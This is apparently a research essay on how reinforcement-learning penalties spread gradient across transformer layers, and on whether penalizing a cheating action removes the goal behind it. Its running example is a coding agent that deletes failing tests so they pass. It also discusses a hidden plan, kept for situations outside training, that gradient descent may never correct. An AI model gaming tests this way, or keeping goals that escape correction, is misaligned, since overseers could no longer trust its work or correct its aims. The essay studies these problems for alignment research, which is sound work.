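Other researchers found that Pre-LN gradients were uneven. Shleifer, Weston and Ott (2021), in *NormFormer*, measured gradients in five layers of a 12-layer language model with 125 million parameters at the beginning of training. In Pre-LN, the early layers had significantly larger gradients than the later ones, while in Post-LN the gradients to early layers quickly vanished. Li, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Mix-LN*, found the same two patterns in a 12-layer model with 130 million parameters, also at the beginning of training.

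The disagreement may come from how the gradients were measured. Xiong and colleagues averaged each weight's gradient over many batches before taking its size, which cancels whatever varies from batch to batch. Shleifer and colleagues took the sizes first and then averaged them. A penalty on one sampled action has a single gradient, so the second method is closer to this case.

### The stream grows with depth

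A Pre-LN stream gets longer as blocks add to it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a reason why later blocks also tend to write more. If L blocks each write an independent vector of length 1, the sum has a length of about √L. After 16 blocks the stream has length 4, so to overwrite what is there, the next block must write a vector about four times as long as the first block's. If every block wrote a vector as long as the stream itself, in an unrelated direction, the stream's squared length would double at each block.

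Training produces growth of this kind. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, tracked a Pre-LN model with 1.5 billion parameters during training. The variance of the stream grew roughly linearly with depth at initialization and exponentially later in training. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, proved that the growth is between linear and exponential when weights and activations are random and independent. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* attributes the large outputs of later blocks to the learned gains on their inputs, since regularization keeps the weights themselves small.

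This growth suggests a rule of thumb that the sensitivity to the stream at any depth is proportional to one over the stream's length there. Suppose a block's output is g times as long as the stream and points in a random direction. Adding it multiplies the stream's squared length by 1 + g². If the block behaves like a random matrix, the signal that returns through it is about g times as long as the signal above it, so the squared sensitivity is also about 1 + g² times as large below the block as above it. Going down through the network, the sensitivity therefore rises by the same factor by which the stream's length falls.

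The rule is only a heuristic, and it is more accurate at initialization than after training. It correctly predicts the larger gradients that Shleifer and colleagues and Li and colleagues found in the early layers of Pre-LN models. Kim and colleagues also found that Pre-LN gradients at initialization grow as they pass back toward the early layers. Xiong and colleagues measured nearly equal gradients in the first and last layers of their six-layer model, but the rule, combined with their bounds on the stream's growth, predicts a first-layer gradient 1.6 to 2 times the last layer's.

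In trained models the rule should predict an even stronger tilt toward the early layers than at initialization, because the stream grows much faster with depth. But Kim and colleagues describe that tilt only at initialization. The rule can fail, for example, when a block lengthens the stream without responding to it. Suppose the stream is (3, 4) and a block adds (3, 4) whatever its input. The stream above the block is (6, 8), with the sensitivity of (0.091, −0.068) from the earlier example. No signal returns through the block, so the sensitivity below it is the same, although the rule predicts twice as much. Kim and colleagues cite research on something similar in trained networks, called "massive activations". These are a few very large values that persist from layer to layer through the skip connections and act as fixed biases.

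Xiong and colleagues' analysis of random weights also assumes that attention spreads evenly over all tokens, whereas trained heads can put nearly all their attention on one. It further assumes that weights and activations are unrelated, but training relates them because later blocks learn to use the outputs of earlier ones.

### Do deep Pre-LN layers receive weak gradients?

Sun and colleagues removed single layers from trained models and tested the models again. In the Pre-LN models DeepSeek-7B, Qwen3-8B and LLaMA2-13B, removing almost any one layer beyond the 18th barely changed the score on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions, while removing an early layer lowered it a lot. BERT-Large, a Post-LN model tested on reading comprehension, showed the opposite pattern. They also computed the derivatives of each block of LLaMA2-7B and found that the deep blocks, including their skip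 connections, were close to the identity, so they pass the stream on nearly unchanged.

Sun and colleagues blame Pre-LN and conclude that the deep layers barely contribute to training. For a penalty, though, a near-identity block only adds little to the signal reaching the layers below it, because the factor √D/‖x‖ on its input is small. That factor doesn't scale the gradient on the block's own weights. If all the blocks above the middle are close to the identity, δ(ℓ+1) is nearly the same for each of them and close to the direct signal that the skip connections carry down. Their corrections then differ mainly because their weights and activations differ. Early layers can still receive more signal, but only from blocks that do respond to the stream.

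The direct evidence for weak gradients in deep Pre-LN layers comes from the start of training, in the models of Li and colleagues and of Shleifer and colleagues. The removal tests instead measure how much the answers depend on a whole layer.

Attempts to strengthen the deep layers have had mixed results. Sun and colleagues divided the normalized input of layer ℓ by √ℓ, which slowed the growth of the stream and improved pretraining in models of up to 7 billion parameters. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that the method did not improve the use of deep layers on three measures and that it concentrated computation in earlier layers.

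Li and colleagues used Post-LN for the first quarter of the layers and Pre-LN for the rest, which made the gradients more even at initialization. After training on human preferences, a billion-parameter model built this way reached a reward of 1.32, against 0.75 for a Pre-LN model. The mixed model had also learned more in pretraining, so we can't infer from the difference which layers the reinforcement learning changed. At 7 billion parameters, they had to cut the Post-LN part to 6.25% of the layers to keep training stable.

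### Normalizing what a block writes

Some newer models normalize a block's output as well as its input:

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + N(f_ℓ(N(x(ℓ)))).

Kim and colleagues call this Peri-LN and name Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 as models that use it. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a similar design in which the gains start at values that shrink with the network's depth. Because every block now writes a list of controlled length, the stream's variance grows roughly linearly with depth.

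Normalization makes the matrix that writes a block's output scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying the matrix by any positive number leaves the normalized output unchanged. The gradient for the matrix is therefore perpendicular to the matrix itself. For example, if a block has one hidden activation equal to 1 and writing weights (3, 4), its output before normalization is (3, 4). With the same incoming signal as before, the gradient for the weights is (0.181, −0.136).

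If the learning rate times p is 1, a penalty changes the weights to (2.819, 4.136). They turn by about 2.6 degrees, and their length rises slightly, from 5 to 5.005. If the weights were (6, 8), the gradient would be half as long and the weights twice as long, so the same penalty would turn them by only 0.65 degrees. The effective step, the change in direction, falls with the square of the weights' length. So does the first-order fall in the log-probability, which depends on the squared gradient. Two otherwise identical blocks whose writing weights have lengths 1 and 2 would receive 80% and 20% of their combined update. (These figures are for plain gradient descent, and Adam changes the size of the step.)

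In the three-weight chain, repeated penalties could shrink a plan weight to zero. Here a step perpendicular to the weights can only lengthen them, whether it comes from a penalty or a reward, and weight decay shortens them again. A penalty on this matrix can change the direction in which a block writes a plan into the stream, but it can't reduce the plan by making the matrix smaller. The penalty can still weaken the block's whole output by reducing the gain γ after the normalization.

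Kim and colleagues also proved a limit on the size of the gradient for each writing weight, and this limit falls as the block's output before normalization gets longer. The gradients in their 1.5-billion-parameter Peri-LN model were consistent from layer to layer both at initialization and at the end of training. In the Post-LN model, gradients still shrank toward the early layers at the end of training.

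### Late against early layers

Squaring the gradient sizes converts them to shares. The figures below are for 32 blocks and leave out the output matrix. Each row assumes that the blocks differ only in the sensitivity that reaches them.

| Assumption | Share of the first 8 blocks | Share of the last 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Every block has the same gradient size | 25% | 25% |
| Sensitivity is one over the stream's length, and each block adds as much squared length as the embedding | 59% | 9% |
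| Sensitivity is one over the stream's length, and the length grows 5% per block | 57% | 5% |
| The Post-LN factor of √(2/3) per block acts alone | under 0.01% | 96% |

The first row is close to what Kim and colleagues measured for Peri-LN. The next two rows describe Pre-LN if the rule of thumb holds, which the evidence supports mainly near the start of training. If the deep blocks of a trained Pre-LN model are close to the identity, the shares within the deep half should be more equal. The last row exaggerates Post-LN because it ignores the signal that returns through the blocks, but the direction agrees with every measurement.

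Of these designs, only Post-LN, which is rare in current language models, gives the action-selecting layers most of the penalty. In a Pre-LN or Peri-LN model, the last few blocks should receive about their proportional share or less. The many earlier blocks, including any that hold a plan, would then together receive most of the penalty that goes to the blocks.

The even gradient profile of Peri-LN may not hold in much deeper models. *LayerRoPE* (2026) trained models of up to 512 layers and found that Post-LN diverged from 192 layers, Peri-LN got worse beyond 96, and Pre-LN stopped improving after 256. These results are losses, not gradient profiles, so they are only indirect evidence.

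All of these profiles come from gradients computed during training on text, many of them at or near initialization. A penalty is applied to a pretrained network and sends a different gradient into its final normalization, so its profile has to be measured during reinforcement learning.

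## Goals and plans that cause an action but receive little gradient

Gradient profiles show how much of a penalty each layer receives, but not whether the correction within a layer reaches the computation that led to the action. Backpropagation corrects each weight according to how much a small change to it would affect the action's probability. Causal responsibility is measured by removing a computation and checking whether the network still takes the action. A goal can be fully responsible for an action even if small changes to the goal would barely affect the action's probability.

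### A goal behind an open gate

Suppose the coding agent's aim of getting the tests to pass works like a switch. A goal weight w multiplies an input x, and the sigmoid function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns the product u = w · x into a gate between 0 and 1. An output weight v then passes the gate's value to the logit for deleting the failing test:

logit = v · σ(w · x) − 2.

The only other action has a logit fixed at 0. With x = 1, w = 6 and v = 4, the gate is 0.9975, the logit is 1.99 and the probability of deletion is 88%. Forcing the gate to 0 lowers the logit to −2 and the probability to 12%. By the removal test, the goal is responsible for nearly all of the agent's preference for deletion.

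The slope of a sigmoid is σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 at an input of 0 but only 0.0025 at an input of 6. At an input of 6, the derivative of the log-probability is 0.120 with respect to the output weight and 0.0012 with respect to the goal weight, so the output weight accounts for 99.99% of the update's squared length. The table varies the goal weight and holds everything else fixed. In every row, closing the gate would reduce the action's probability to 12%.

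| Gate input | Slope of the gate | Probability of deletion | Share of goal weight | Share of output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0025 | 88% | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 87% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 0.105 | 82% | 18.5% | 81.5% |
| 1 | 0.197 | 72% | 53.6% | 46.4% |
| 0 | 0.25 | 50% | 80.0% | 20.0% |

The goal weight's share of the penalty shrinks as the goal gets stronger, and it differs by a factor of about 50 between the first two rows, even though the agents in those rows behave almost identically.

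### Where the distinction comes from

Researchers met this problem in attribution, which assigns responsibility for a network's output to parts of the input or the network. The obvious first attempt is to use the gradient. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a counterexample, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient method gives x no credit, although the output would have been 0 if x had been 0. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) defines saturation as this flattening of the output around the input.

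Both common remedies compare the input with a baseline, such as a black image. DeepLIFT replaces the slope with the change in output divided by the change in input, both measured from the baseline to the actual value. Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the difference between the two. In the counterexample with a baseline of 0, it gives x a credit of 1, the whole change in the output. A policy-gradient update has no baseline input and uses only the slope at the actual input, so it has the flaw that these methods fix.

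Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks with the same outputs for every input get the same attributions. Gradients with respect to the input meet this requirement, but weight updates don't. In the two-weight network, swapping the weights left the outputs unchanged but moved most of the correction from one layer to the other. This would be a defect in an explanation, but it is how a penalty changes the weights.

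A similar comparison exists inside language models. Activation patching replaces one component's activation with its value from a different prompt, reruns the rest of the network and records the change in the output. This tests causation directly but needs a forward pass for every component, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B in *AtP*. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass by multiplying each activation's gradient by the change in the activation. A penalty uses the same gradients, so when the estimate fails, the penalty also misses something important.

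Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching seriously underestimates the effects of some components, many of them the queries and keys of attention heads. If a head puts a weight of 0.99 on one token, replacing the key could reduce this weight to 0.01, a change of 0.98. This requires the token's attention score to fall by 9.2. At a weight of 0.99, the slope of the weight with respect to the score is only 0.0099, so the gradient predicts a change of 0.09. Kramár and colleagues correct the estimate by recomputing the softmax exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead flags the unreliable estimates and corrects them with second derivatives, but ordinary training uses neither correction.

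They also found that the estimate can fail without any flat functions. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, with opposite signs. When these two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can make the estimate of the total effect far too low.

Penalties can create such a cancellation. The planning unit described earlier affected a logit of b + c · a, directly through b and through a plan in c · a. If a and c start at 1 and b at 0, and the penalties continue in tiny steps until the logit reaches 0, the plan still adds 0.43 to the logit and the direct weight subtracts 0.43. Both plan weights have kept 65% of their size. The unit's total effect on the action is now zero, so further penalties don't change the weights that compute the unit's output. Removing the unit would not change the action either, even though the plan is still there.

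### Plans that compete, and plans that are off

Suppose two plans both lead to deletion, and the logit for deletion is the larger of their strengths, 2 and 1.9. Only the stronger plan has a nonzero derivative, so penalizing a sampled deletion lowers that plan (to 1.88 if the learning rate times the penalty p is 1) and leaves the other unchanged. The other plan is now the stronger one, and the next penalty lowers it to 1.77. Redundancy therefore delays the correction of plans that are active together, but repeated penalties lower both.

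The removal test works poorly here too. Removing the stronger plan lowers the probability of deletion only from 88% to 87%, and removing the weaker one doesn't change it, but removing both lowers it to 50%. Someone who tested one plan at a time would conclude that neither mattered much.

Penalties work less well when the logit is a minimum than when it is a maximum. Suppose the logit is the smaller of two strengths, a goal at 3 and an opportunity at 1, so that the agent needs both to act. The goal's derivative is zero, even though removing the goal would lower the logit to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function and numbers to show how attribution methods disagree. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, whereas a method based on Shapley values, from the economics of sharing costs, gives each input half. They call preferring either result "somewhat subjective".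 Repeated penalties help with a maximum, but here they lower the opportunity's strength further below the goal's, so the goal's derivative stays at zero.

A plan's weights can also get no correction because the plan is inactive on the penalized input, as with the repair unit in the small network. Similarly, a penalty on deletion does not change a backup plan for cheating, such as rewriting the test, if the agent computes that plan only when deletion is impossible and the two plans share no weights.

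### The argument that penalties spare goals

These cases bear on the guess that a penalty mostly changes the late layers. The argument for it is that the last layers set the logits, so a small change there is enough to suppress the action. A goal acts only through many later steps, so the action is less sensitive to it. Training changes each weight in proportion to how sensitive the action is to it, so the last layers change most. Once they have made the action rare, the penalties stop, and the goal survives.

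Training with backpropagation changes all the weights at once, even when a small change in the last layers would be enough to make the penalized action less likely. In a chain of ten equal weights, the last one gets 10% of the update. When Tomihari trained only a language model's output matrix for an epoch, the reward hardly improved.

A goal receives little gradient when a step between it and the action is flat, so that small changes in the step's input barely change its output. The claim about sensitivity confuses this saturation with depth. Skip connections carry the direct signal to the first block as strongly as to the last, and in Pre-LN models the early layers had larger gradients at the start of training. The flat step might be in a late layer, where it also reduces the gradient to the late computations that feed it.

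That weights change in proportion to their sensitivity holds for plain gradient descent, although Adam rescales the steps.

The best part of the argument is the last step, in which the late layers solve the problem and the penalties stop. In the gated network, with the learning rate times p equal to 1, ten penalized draws lower the probability of deletion from 88% to 38%. The output weight falls from 4 to 1.5, but the goal weight falls only from 6 to 5.98. The agent now usually leaves the test alone and still has practically the same goal.

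This assumes that the goal leads to only one kind of bad action. Suppose instead that a goal weight of 1 leads to ten different tricks, each through its own late weight of 1, and the trainer penalizes each trick once in the same batch. Each late weight receives one correction, while the goal weight receives the sum of ten, so the goal weight's share of the update is 91%. Penalizing many different tricks is therefore a much better way to weaken a shared goal than penalizing one trick many times. For the goal behind the gate, though, the trainer would have to penalize about 10,000 different tricks to raise the goal weight's share to half.

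*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* raises a related doubt about how credit assignment could improve an agent's internal search for good plans instead of adding rules of thumb for particular situations. That doubt is about whether rewards can build a planner, whereas the late-layer argument is about whether penalties can dismantle one.

### The argument that gradients reach whatever drove the action

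The opposite view is that a penalty weakens the computations that produced the action, including goals. One argument for this comes from shard theory, a research program that explains an agent's values by the computations that past rewards strengthened. According to *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, reward events in policy-gradient training roughly strengthen the computations that came before them. The resulting values are sets of such computations, each of which activates in situations like those where it earned reward. By the same reasoning, a penalty should weaken the computations that came before it.

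The shard account can blur the difference between a computation that was active and one that had influence. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the program, illustrates credit assignment with a guess that a reward in the human brain strengthens everything that was active over the previous 30 seconds, but not activity just before that. The overview accepts that this rule would also strengthen irrelevant activity, which it calls "splash damage", but expects the effect to average out because random activity comes before penalties as often as before rewards. This rule would give a saturated goal its full correction, because the goal was active. Backpropagation causes little splash damage, but it also gives the saturated goal little correction.

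Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose make a stronger claim in their essay *AI is easy to control*. If an AI is secretly planning to kill its user, they write, "gradient descent will notice this" and make such planning less likely, because training can take apart the circuitry behind the plot and turn it into circuits that improve performance (quoted in Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*). In *quick takes on ai is easy to control*, Pope explains that the essay calls AI systems "white boxes" in the sense that optimization with access to a system's insides gives better control than optimization without it, even if the person running the optimization has no idea how the system works.

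Backpropagation computes a correct derivative for every weight, but a derivative predicts only the effect of small changes. In the gated network, the derivative of 0.0012 for the goal weight is accurate, even though the gate accounts for the difference between 88% and 12%. The derivatives don't measure the effect of removing the goal.

Reusing a plan's circuitry also requires a gradient. If the plan affects the probabilities of the actions that the trainer rewards or penalizes, the weights behind it get a gradient, and training can weaken them or put them to another use. If the plan is active but affects none of those actions, its weights get no gradient through it. They may still change because other computations use them or because weight decay shrinks them, but these changes don't depend on whether the plan is bad. A secret plan to act only in a situation outside training fits this description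 better than Belrose and Pope's.

Byrnes objects on different grounds. He writes that a person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it and the brain doesn't necessarily overwrite it, so the argument fails for human brains. His tentative explanation is that the brain mostly edits desires by a cruder method than gradient descent, learning from errors in predicted reward. The objection is therefore relevant to AI systems that learn as he thinks brains do. For systems trained like current language models, he says both optimistic and pessimistic accounts sound plausible. The saturated gate is a better counterexample for those systems because it makes the argument fail under exact gradient descent.

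### Can repeated penalties reach a saturated goal?

Someone who holds the second view can reply that saturation is temporary. Each penalty lowers the gate's input a little, which makes the slope steeper, so later penalties have more effect. This does happen if we hold the output weight at 4 and keep penalizing deletion. The gate's input falls from 6 to 0 in about 830 penalized draws, but moving from 6 to 5 takes about 530 of them, while moving from 1 to 0 takes three.

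When the output weight can also change, the gate never leaves the range where the goal weight receives little gradient. Under tiny steps, v²/2 − w − e^w stays constant, so when the output weight has fallen from 4 to 0, the goal weight is still at 5.98. If the penalties continue, the output weight becomes negative. The gate then makes deletion less likely, so each further penalty pushes the goal weight back up.

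The reply therefore holds only if something keeps the late weight from changing. For example, the late weight might also support actions that training rewards, so that the corrections to it cancel.

A better reply is that the gate may not be saturated in every situation. Suppose the input x is 0.25 in a case where it is less clear that deleting the test would help. The gate's input is then 1.5 instead of 6, and the goal weight's derivative is about 28 times as large. The goal weight still receives only about 3% of that update, but this is more than 300 times its share in the clear case. If real goals behave like this gate, penalties weaken a goal more in borderline situations than in situations where the agent is certain to act on it.

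### Trained networks with a located goal or plan

This matters in practice only if real goals and plans sit in flat regions. Researchers have located a goal or a plan in a few small networks trained with reinforcement learning.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a 3.5-million-parameter agent trained with PPO to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. In other mazes, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances, such as the distance from the fork in the path to the cheese, predicted its choice correctly 82.4% of the time, whereas always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. So the agent has at least two goals, and which one it pursues depends partly on the maze. A penalty in a maze where it heads for the cheese may have little effect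 on the goal of reaching the corner.

About halfway through a maze-solving network, researchers found 11 of 128 channels whose activations track the position of the cheese. When they replaced these activations with ones from a maze that had the cheese somewhere else, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the replacements came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Setting one of the 32,768 activations at that depth to a large value often sent the agent to a different part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself steered the agent more effectively than editing all 11 channels, which suggests that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits the researchers hadn't found.

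Another result from the maze agent looks like saturation. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it from the activations at the fork made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it a second time had no effect. A gate at 6 behaves this way, since closing it changes the output much more than opening it further does. But the effect of such a large edit is weak evidence about the slope for small changes, and the addition may have failed for other reasons. With the vector for the corner goal, adding worked and subtracting did nothing.

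In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent has three recurrent layers, and each runs three times before every move. Simple classifiers could predict from the activations which direction the agent would later step onto each square from, and which direction it would push a box off it. The classifiers worked about equally well in all three layers.

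To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues took levels with a short route and a long one and edited one layer's activations so that the agent represented the long route as its plan. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so after similar-sized edits with random vectors.

| Edited layer | Agent's own route | Random edit | Route of a box | Random edit |
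|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Editing the last layer worked best for both kinds of route. This agent's last layer holds the plan too, so its planning isn't separate from its late layers, and a penalty that mainly changed the last layer could still change the planning.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how another Sokoban network builds its plans. Certain channels hold future moves, and small filters extend these moves forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. At an obstacle, negative values spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, which lets a different route develop. The network computes each plan afresh, so no weight stores the plan for a particular level. A penalty on a bad push can only change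 the filters, which the network applies at every square in every level, so correcting one bad plan changes how the network plans in general.

Training on rewards produced the goals and plans in all of these networks. The maze agent got a reward only when it reached the cheese, and the channels that track the cheese lie several layers below the actions, so derivatives from the agent's moves must have shaped computations in the middle of the network. In the Sokoban agent, the readable plans became clearer over the first 50 million steps of training, as the agent became able to solve more levels when given extra time to compute. This is good evidence against the strong version of the late-layer argument, that training changes only the last few layers. But a goal that is still forming has not had time to saturate, and weakening a fully formed goal may be harder than forming it.

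Mini and colleagues and Bush and colleagues measured causal responsibility by editing activations in trained networks. Nobody appears to have measured the gradient that a penalty would send to the maze agent's cheese channels or to the Sokoban agent's plans. This would take one backward pass per move, and comparing the gradients with the effects of the edits would show whether the goal is saturated. If the maze agent's moves are as insensitive to the cheese channels as the failed addition suggests, penalizing it for walking to the cheese would barely change those channels, and most of the correction would go to the layers that turn their signal into a move.

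## From the gradient to the weight change

The shares calculated so far are for plain gradient descent. Language models are commonly trained with Adam, which uses the same backward pass but divides the penalty differently.

### Adam's first step

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, described an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient g and one of the squared gradient:

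m ← β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g,  and  v ← β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · g².

Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small early in training, so at step t Adam divides them by 1 − β₁^t and 1 − β₂^t. Writing m̂ and v̂ for the results, the weight changes by

Δw = −α · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).

Kingma and Ba suggest β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. For a penalty, g is p times the derivative of log π(a) with respect to the weight.

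On the first step, m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals the absolute value of g, so their ratio is +1 or −1. Every weight therefore moves by α, unless its gradient is so small that ε matters. To first order, the log-probability falls by α times the sum of the absolute derivatives, and a layer's share of the fall is its share of that sum. In the three-weight chain with weights of 2, 0.5 and 1, the derivatives are 0.134, 0.538 and 0.269. Their shares are 14.3%, 57.1% and 28.6%, compared with 4.8%, 76.2% and 19.0% when the derivatives are squared first.

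The same calculation for some earlier cases gives:

| Case | Parts compared | Shares with plain gradient descent | Shares on Adam's first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain with weights 2, 0.5 and 1 | Goal, plan, last weight | 4.8%, 76.2%, 19.0% | 14.3%, 57.1%, 28.6% |
| Chain with a skip around the plan, weights 2, 0.5 and 1/3 | Goal, plan, last weight | 2.6%, 4.6%, 92.8% | 12%, 16%, 72% |
| Goal behind a gate with input 6 | Goal weight, output weight | 0.01%, 99.99% | 1%, 99% |
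| 32 Pre-LN blocks, stream 5% longer after each | First 8 blocks, last 8 blocks | 57%, 5% | 41%, 13% |

Adam makes the division more even in every row without changing which part gets the most. The shares still depend on weight sizes, but in a chain, a weight's share is now proportional to one over the weight instead of one over its square.

Adam also gives a larger share of the update to layers whose gradient is spread over many weights. Suppose one layer has a single weight with a gradient of 1, and another has 100 weights with gradients of 0.1. The two layers' gradients have the same norm, so plain gradient descent gives each layer half of the update. Adam gives the second layer 91%.

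### A saturated goal under Adam

Adam also changes how repeated penalties affect the gated goal. With plain gradient descent, the output weight fell from 4 to 1.5 while the goal weight fell only from 6 to 5.98. If Adam moves both by the same amount at each step, the goal weight is at 3.5 when the output weight reaches 1.5. The gate is still 97% open in the clear case, but in the borderline case, where x is 0.25, it has gone from 82% open to 71%. A small gradient therefore protects a goal less under Adam than under plain gradient descent, as long as the gradient keeps the same sign.

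Adam scales each weight's gradient as a whole, so it makes up for a small penalty gradient only if the goal weight receives little other gradient. Suppose that other situations send the weight gradients of about 0.12 with random signs, while the penalty contributes a steady 0.0012. The average of the squares then mostly reflects the larger gradients, and the penalty moves the weight by only about 1% of α per step.

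### Many steps and consistent signs

Over many steps, a weight's average movement per step is about α times the mean of its gradient divided by the gradient's root mean square. Kingma and Ba loosely call this ratio the signal-to-noise ratio. If the gradient always has the same size but is positive in a fraction q of the steps, the ratio is 2q − 1. A weight whose gradient always has the same sign moves by α per step, and one whose gradient is positive 55% of the time moves by 0.1α per step on average.

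One weight might have gradients of size 10 that are positive 55% of the time, while another has a gradient that is always 0.1. Over many steps, plain gradient descent moves the first weight ten times as far as the second, and the first accounts for 99% of the first-order decrease in the loss. Adam moves the second weight ten times as far as the first, and each accounts for half of the decrease.

Penalizing many different tricks, as advised earlier, helps less with Adam. When one goal weight led to ten tricks, each through its own late weight, penalizing all ten in one batch gave the goal weight 91% of the update. On Adam's first step it gets 50%, the same as with a single trick, because Adam moves it no further despite its ten-times-larger gradient. The variety still helps over a longer run. If each batch penalizes one of the ten tricks at random, the goal weight gets a gradient in every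 batch and each late weight in only about a tenth of them, so the goal weight's share settles at about 76%.

Multiplying every gradient by the same number multiplies m̂ by that number and v̂ by its square, so the step stays the same. Doubling all rewards and penalties therefore changes almost nothing, but doubling only the penalties can change the sign of the summed gradient for a weight that also receives gradients from rewards.

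Adam can briefly take unusually large steps when a weight's gradient suddenly grows. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculated Adam's step size when 100,000 steps of almost no gradient are followed by a run of large, equal gradients. The step peaked at 6.57 times the learning rate after 12 large gradients, then fell back toward the learning rate. So the first penalties to reach a long-unused computation could move its weights unusually far. They consider this unlikely in reinforcement learning because about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step, but they did not measure the ratio of step size to learning rate during training.

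### Clipping, weight decay and a reference model

Gradient clipping scales down the whole gradient when its norm exceeds a limit. Every weight's gradient shrinks by the same factor, so the shares for that step don't change. With Adam, clipping mainly reduces how much an unusual batch counts in the running averages.

The version of weight decay that language-model trainers use with Adam also subtracts α · λ · w from each weight, whatever its gradient. With λ = 0.01 and a weight of 0.01, that is a ten-thousandth of a full Adam step. This can matter over a long pretraining run, but at the small learning rates of reinforcement learning it does very little to remove a goal.

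Some training objectives subtract a multiple of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. If training starts from the reference model, this term has no gradient at first. Once the policy drifts, the term's gradient moves the probabilities back toward the reference model's, including where a penalty on one behavior has disturbed another. Because the term compares probabilities rather than weights, backpropagation divides its gradient by the same rules as the penalty's. The KL term can protect a goal that many acceptable behaviors depend on, since weakening the goal would change all of them.

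### Corrections that cancel

Rewards can protect a goal more directly. Suppose a coding agent's goal of getting the tests to pass leads it to delete a failing test in one situation and fix the bug in another. One upstream weight affects both actions, with a sensitivity of 0.4 in each situation. Each situation also has its own late weight, with the same sensitivity. The trainer penalizes the deletion with an advantage of −1 and rewards the fix with an advantage of +1.

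| Weight | Change from the penalty | Change from the reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upstream weight | −0.4α | +0.4α | 0 |
| Late weight for deleting | −0.4α | 0 | −0.4α |
| Late weight for fixing | 0 | +0.4α | +0.4α |

With the penalty alone, the shared weight would account for half of the fall in the deletion's log-probability, but with both, the late weight accounts for all of it. These figures are for plain gradient descent, but Adam also leaves the shared weight unchanged because its total gradient is zero. The agent learns when to delete and when to fix, and its aim is as strong as before.

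If penalty and reward batches alternate, their gradients nearly cancel in Adam's running average. With β₁ = 0.9, the shared weight moves back and forth by about 5% of the learning rate α.

The total correction to a weight is α times the sum, over all sampled actions, of the advantage times the sensitivity. In GRPO, comparing the answers in a group cancels the corrections to an opening sentence they all share, and it can also cancel the corrections to a goal. This happens if the goal's weights have the same average sensitivity per token in the honest answers as in the cheating one.

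The cancellation fails, for example, when a goal favors cheating over honest work. If the goal's sensitivity is +0.4 for the deletion and −0.4 for the fix, then penalizing the deletion and rewarding the fix both lower the shared weight, by 0.8α in total. A trainer who wants to weaken such a goal should therefore reward the honest alternative as well as penalize the cheat.

The rewarded action may also already be nearly certain. If its probability rises from 50% to 99%, the factor 1 − π(a) reduces its sensitivity from 0.4 to 0.008, and the penalty has the larger effect on the shared weight. That weight then falls until the rewarded action becomes less certain and its gradient grows again.

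A goal in a real network involves many weights, and the two corrections cancel completely only if the two situations have the same pattern of gradients over all those weights. If the patterns differ, some weights still change.

### What LoRA leaves out

LoRA restricts the weights that can change at all. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the pretrained weights and trained small matrices added to the layers. An adapted layer computes

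y = Wx + B(Ax),

where A turns the input into r numbers, B turns those into a change in the output, and r is much smaller than the width of the layer. If δ is the sensitivity to y, the gradients of log π(a) are

δ(Ax)ᵀ for B,  and  Bᵀδxᵀ for A.

*The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) describes the default LoRA initialization, which sets B to zero and A to random numbers so that training starts from the pretrained model. Because B is zero, A's gradient is zero on the first step, so the first update changes only B. If both started at zero, neither would ever change. A starts to change on the second step.

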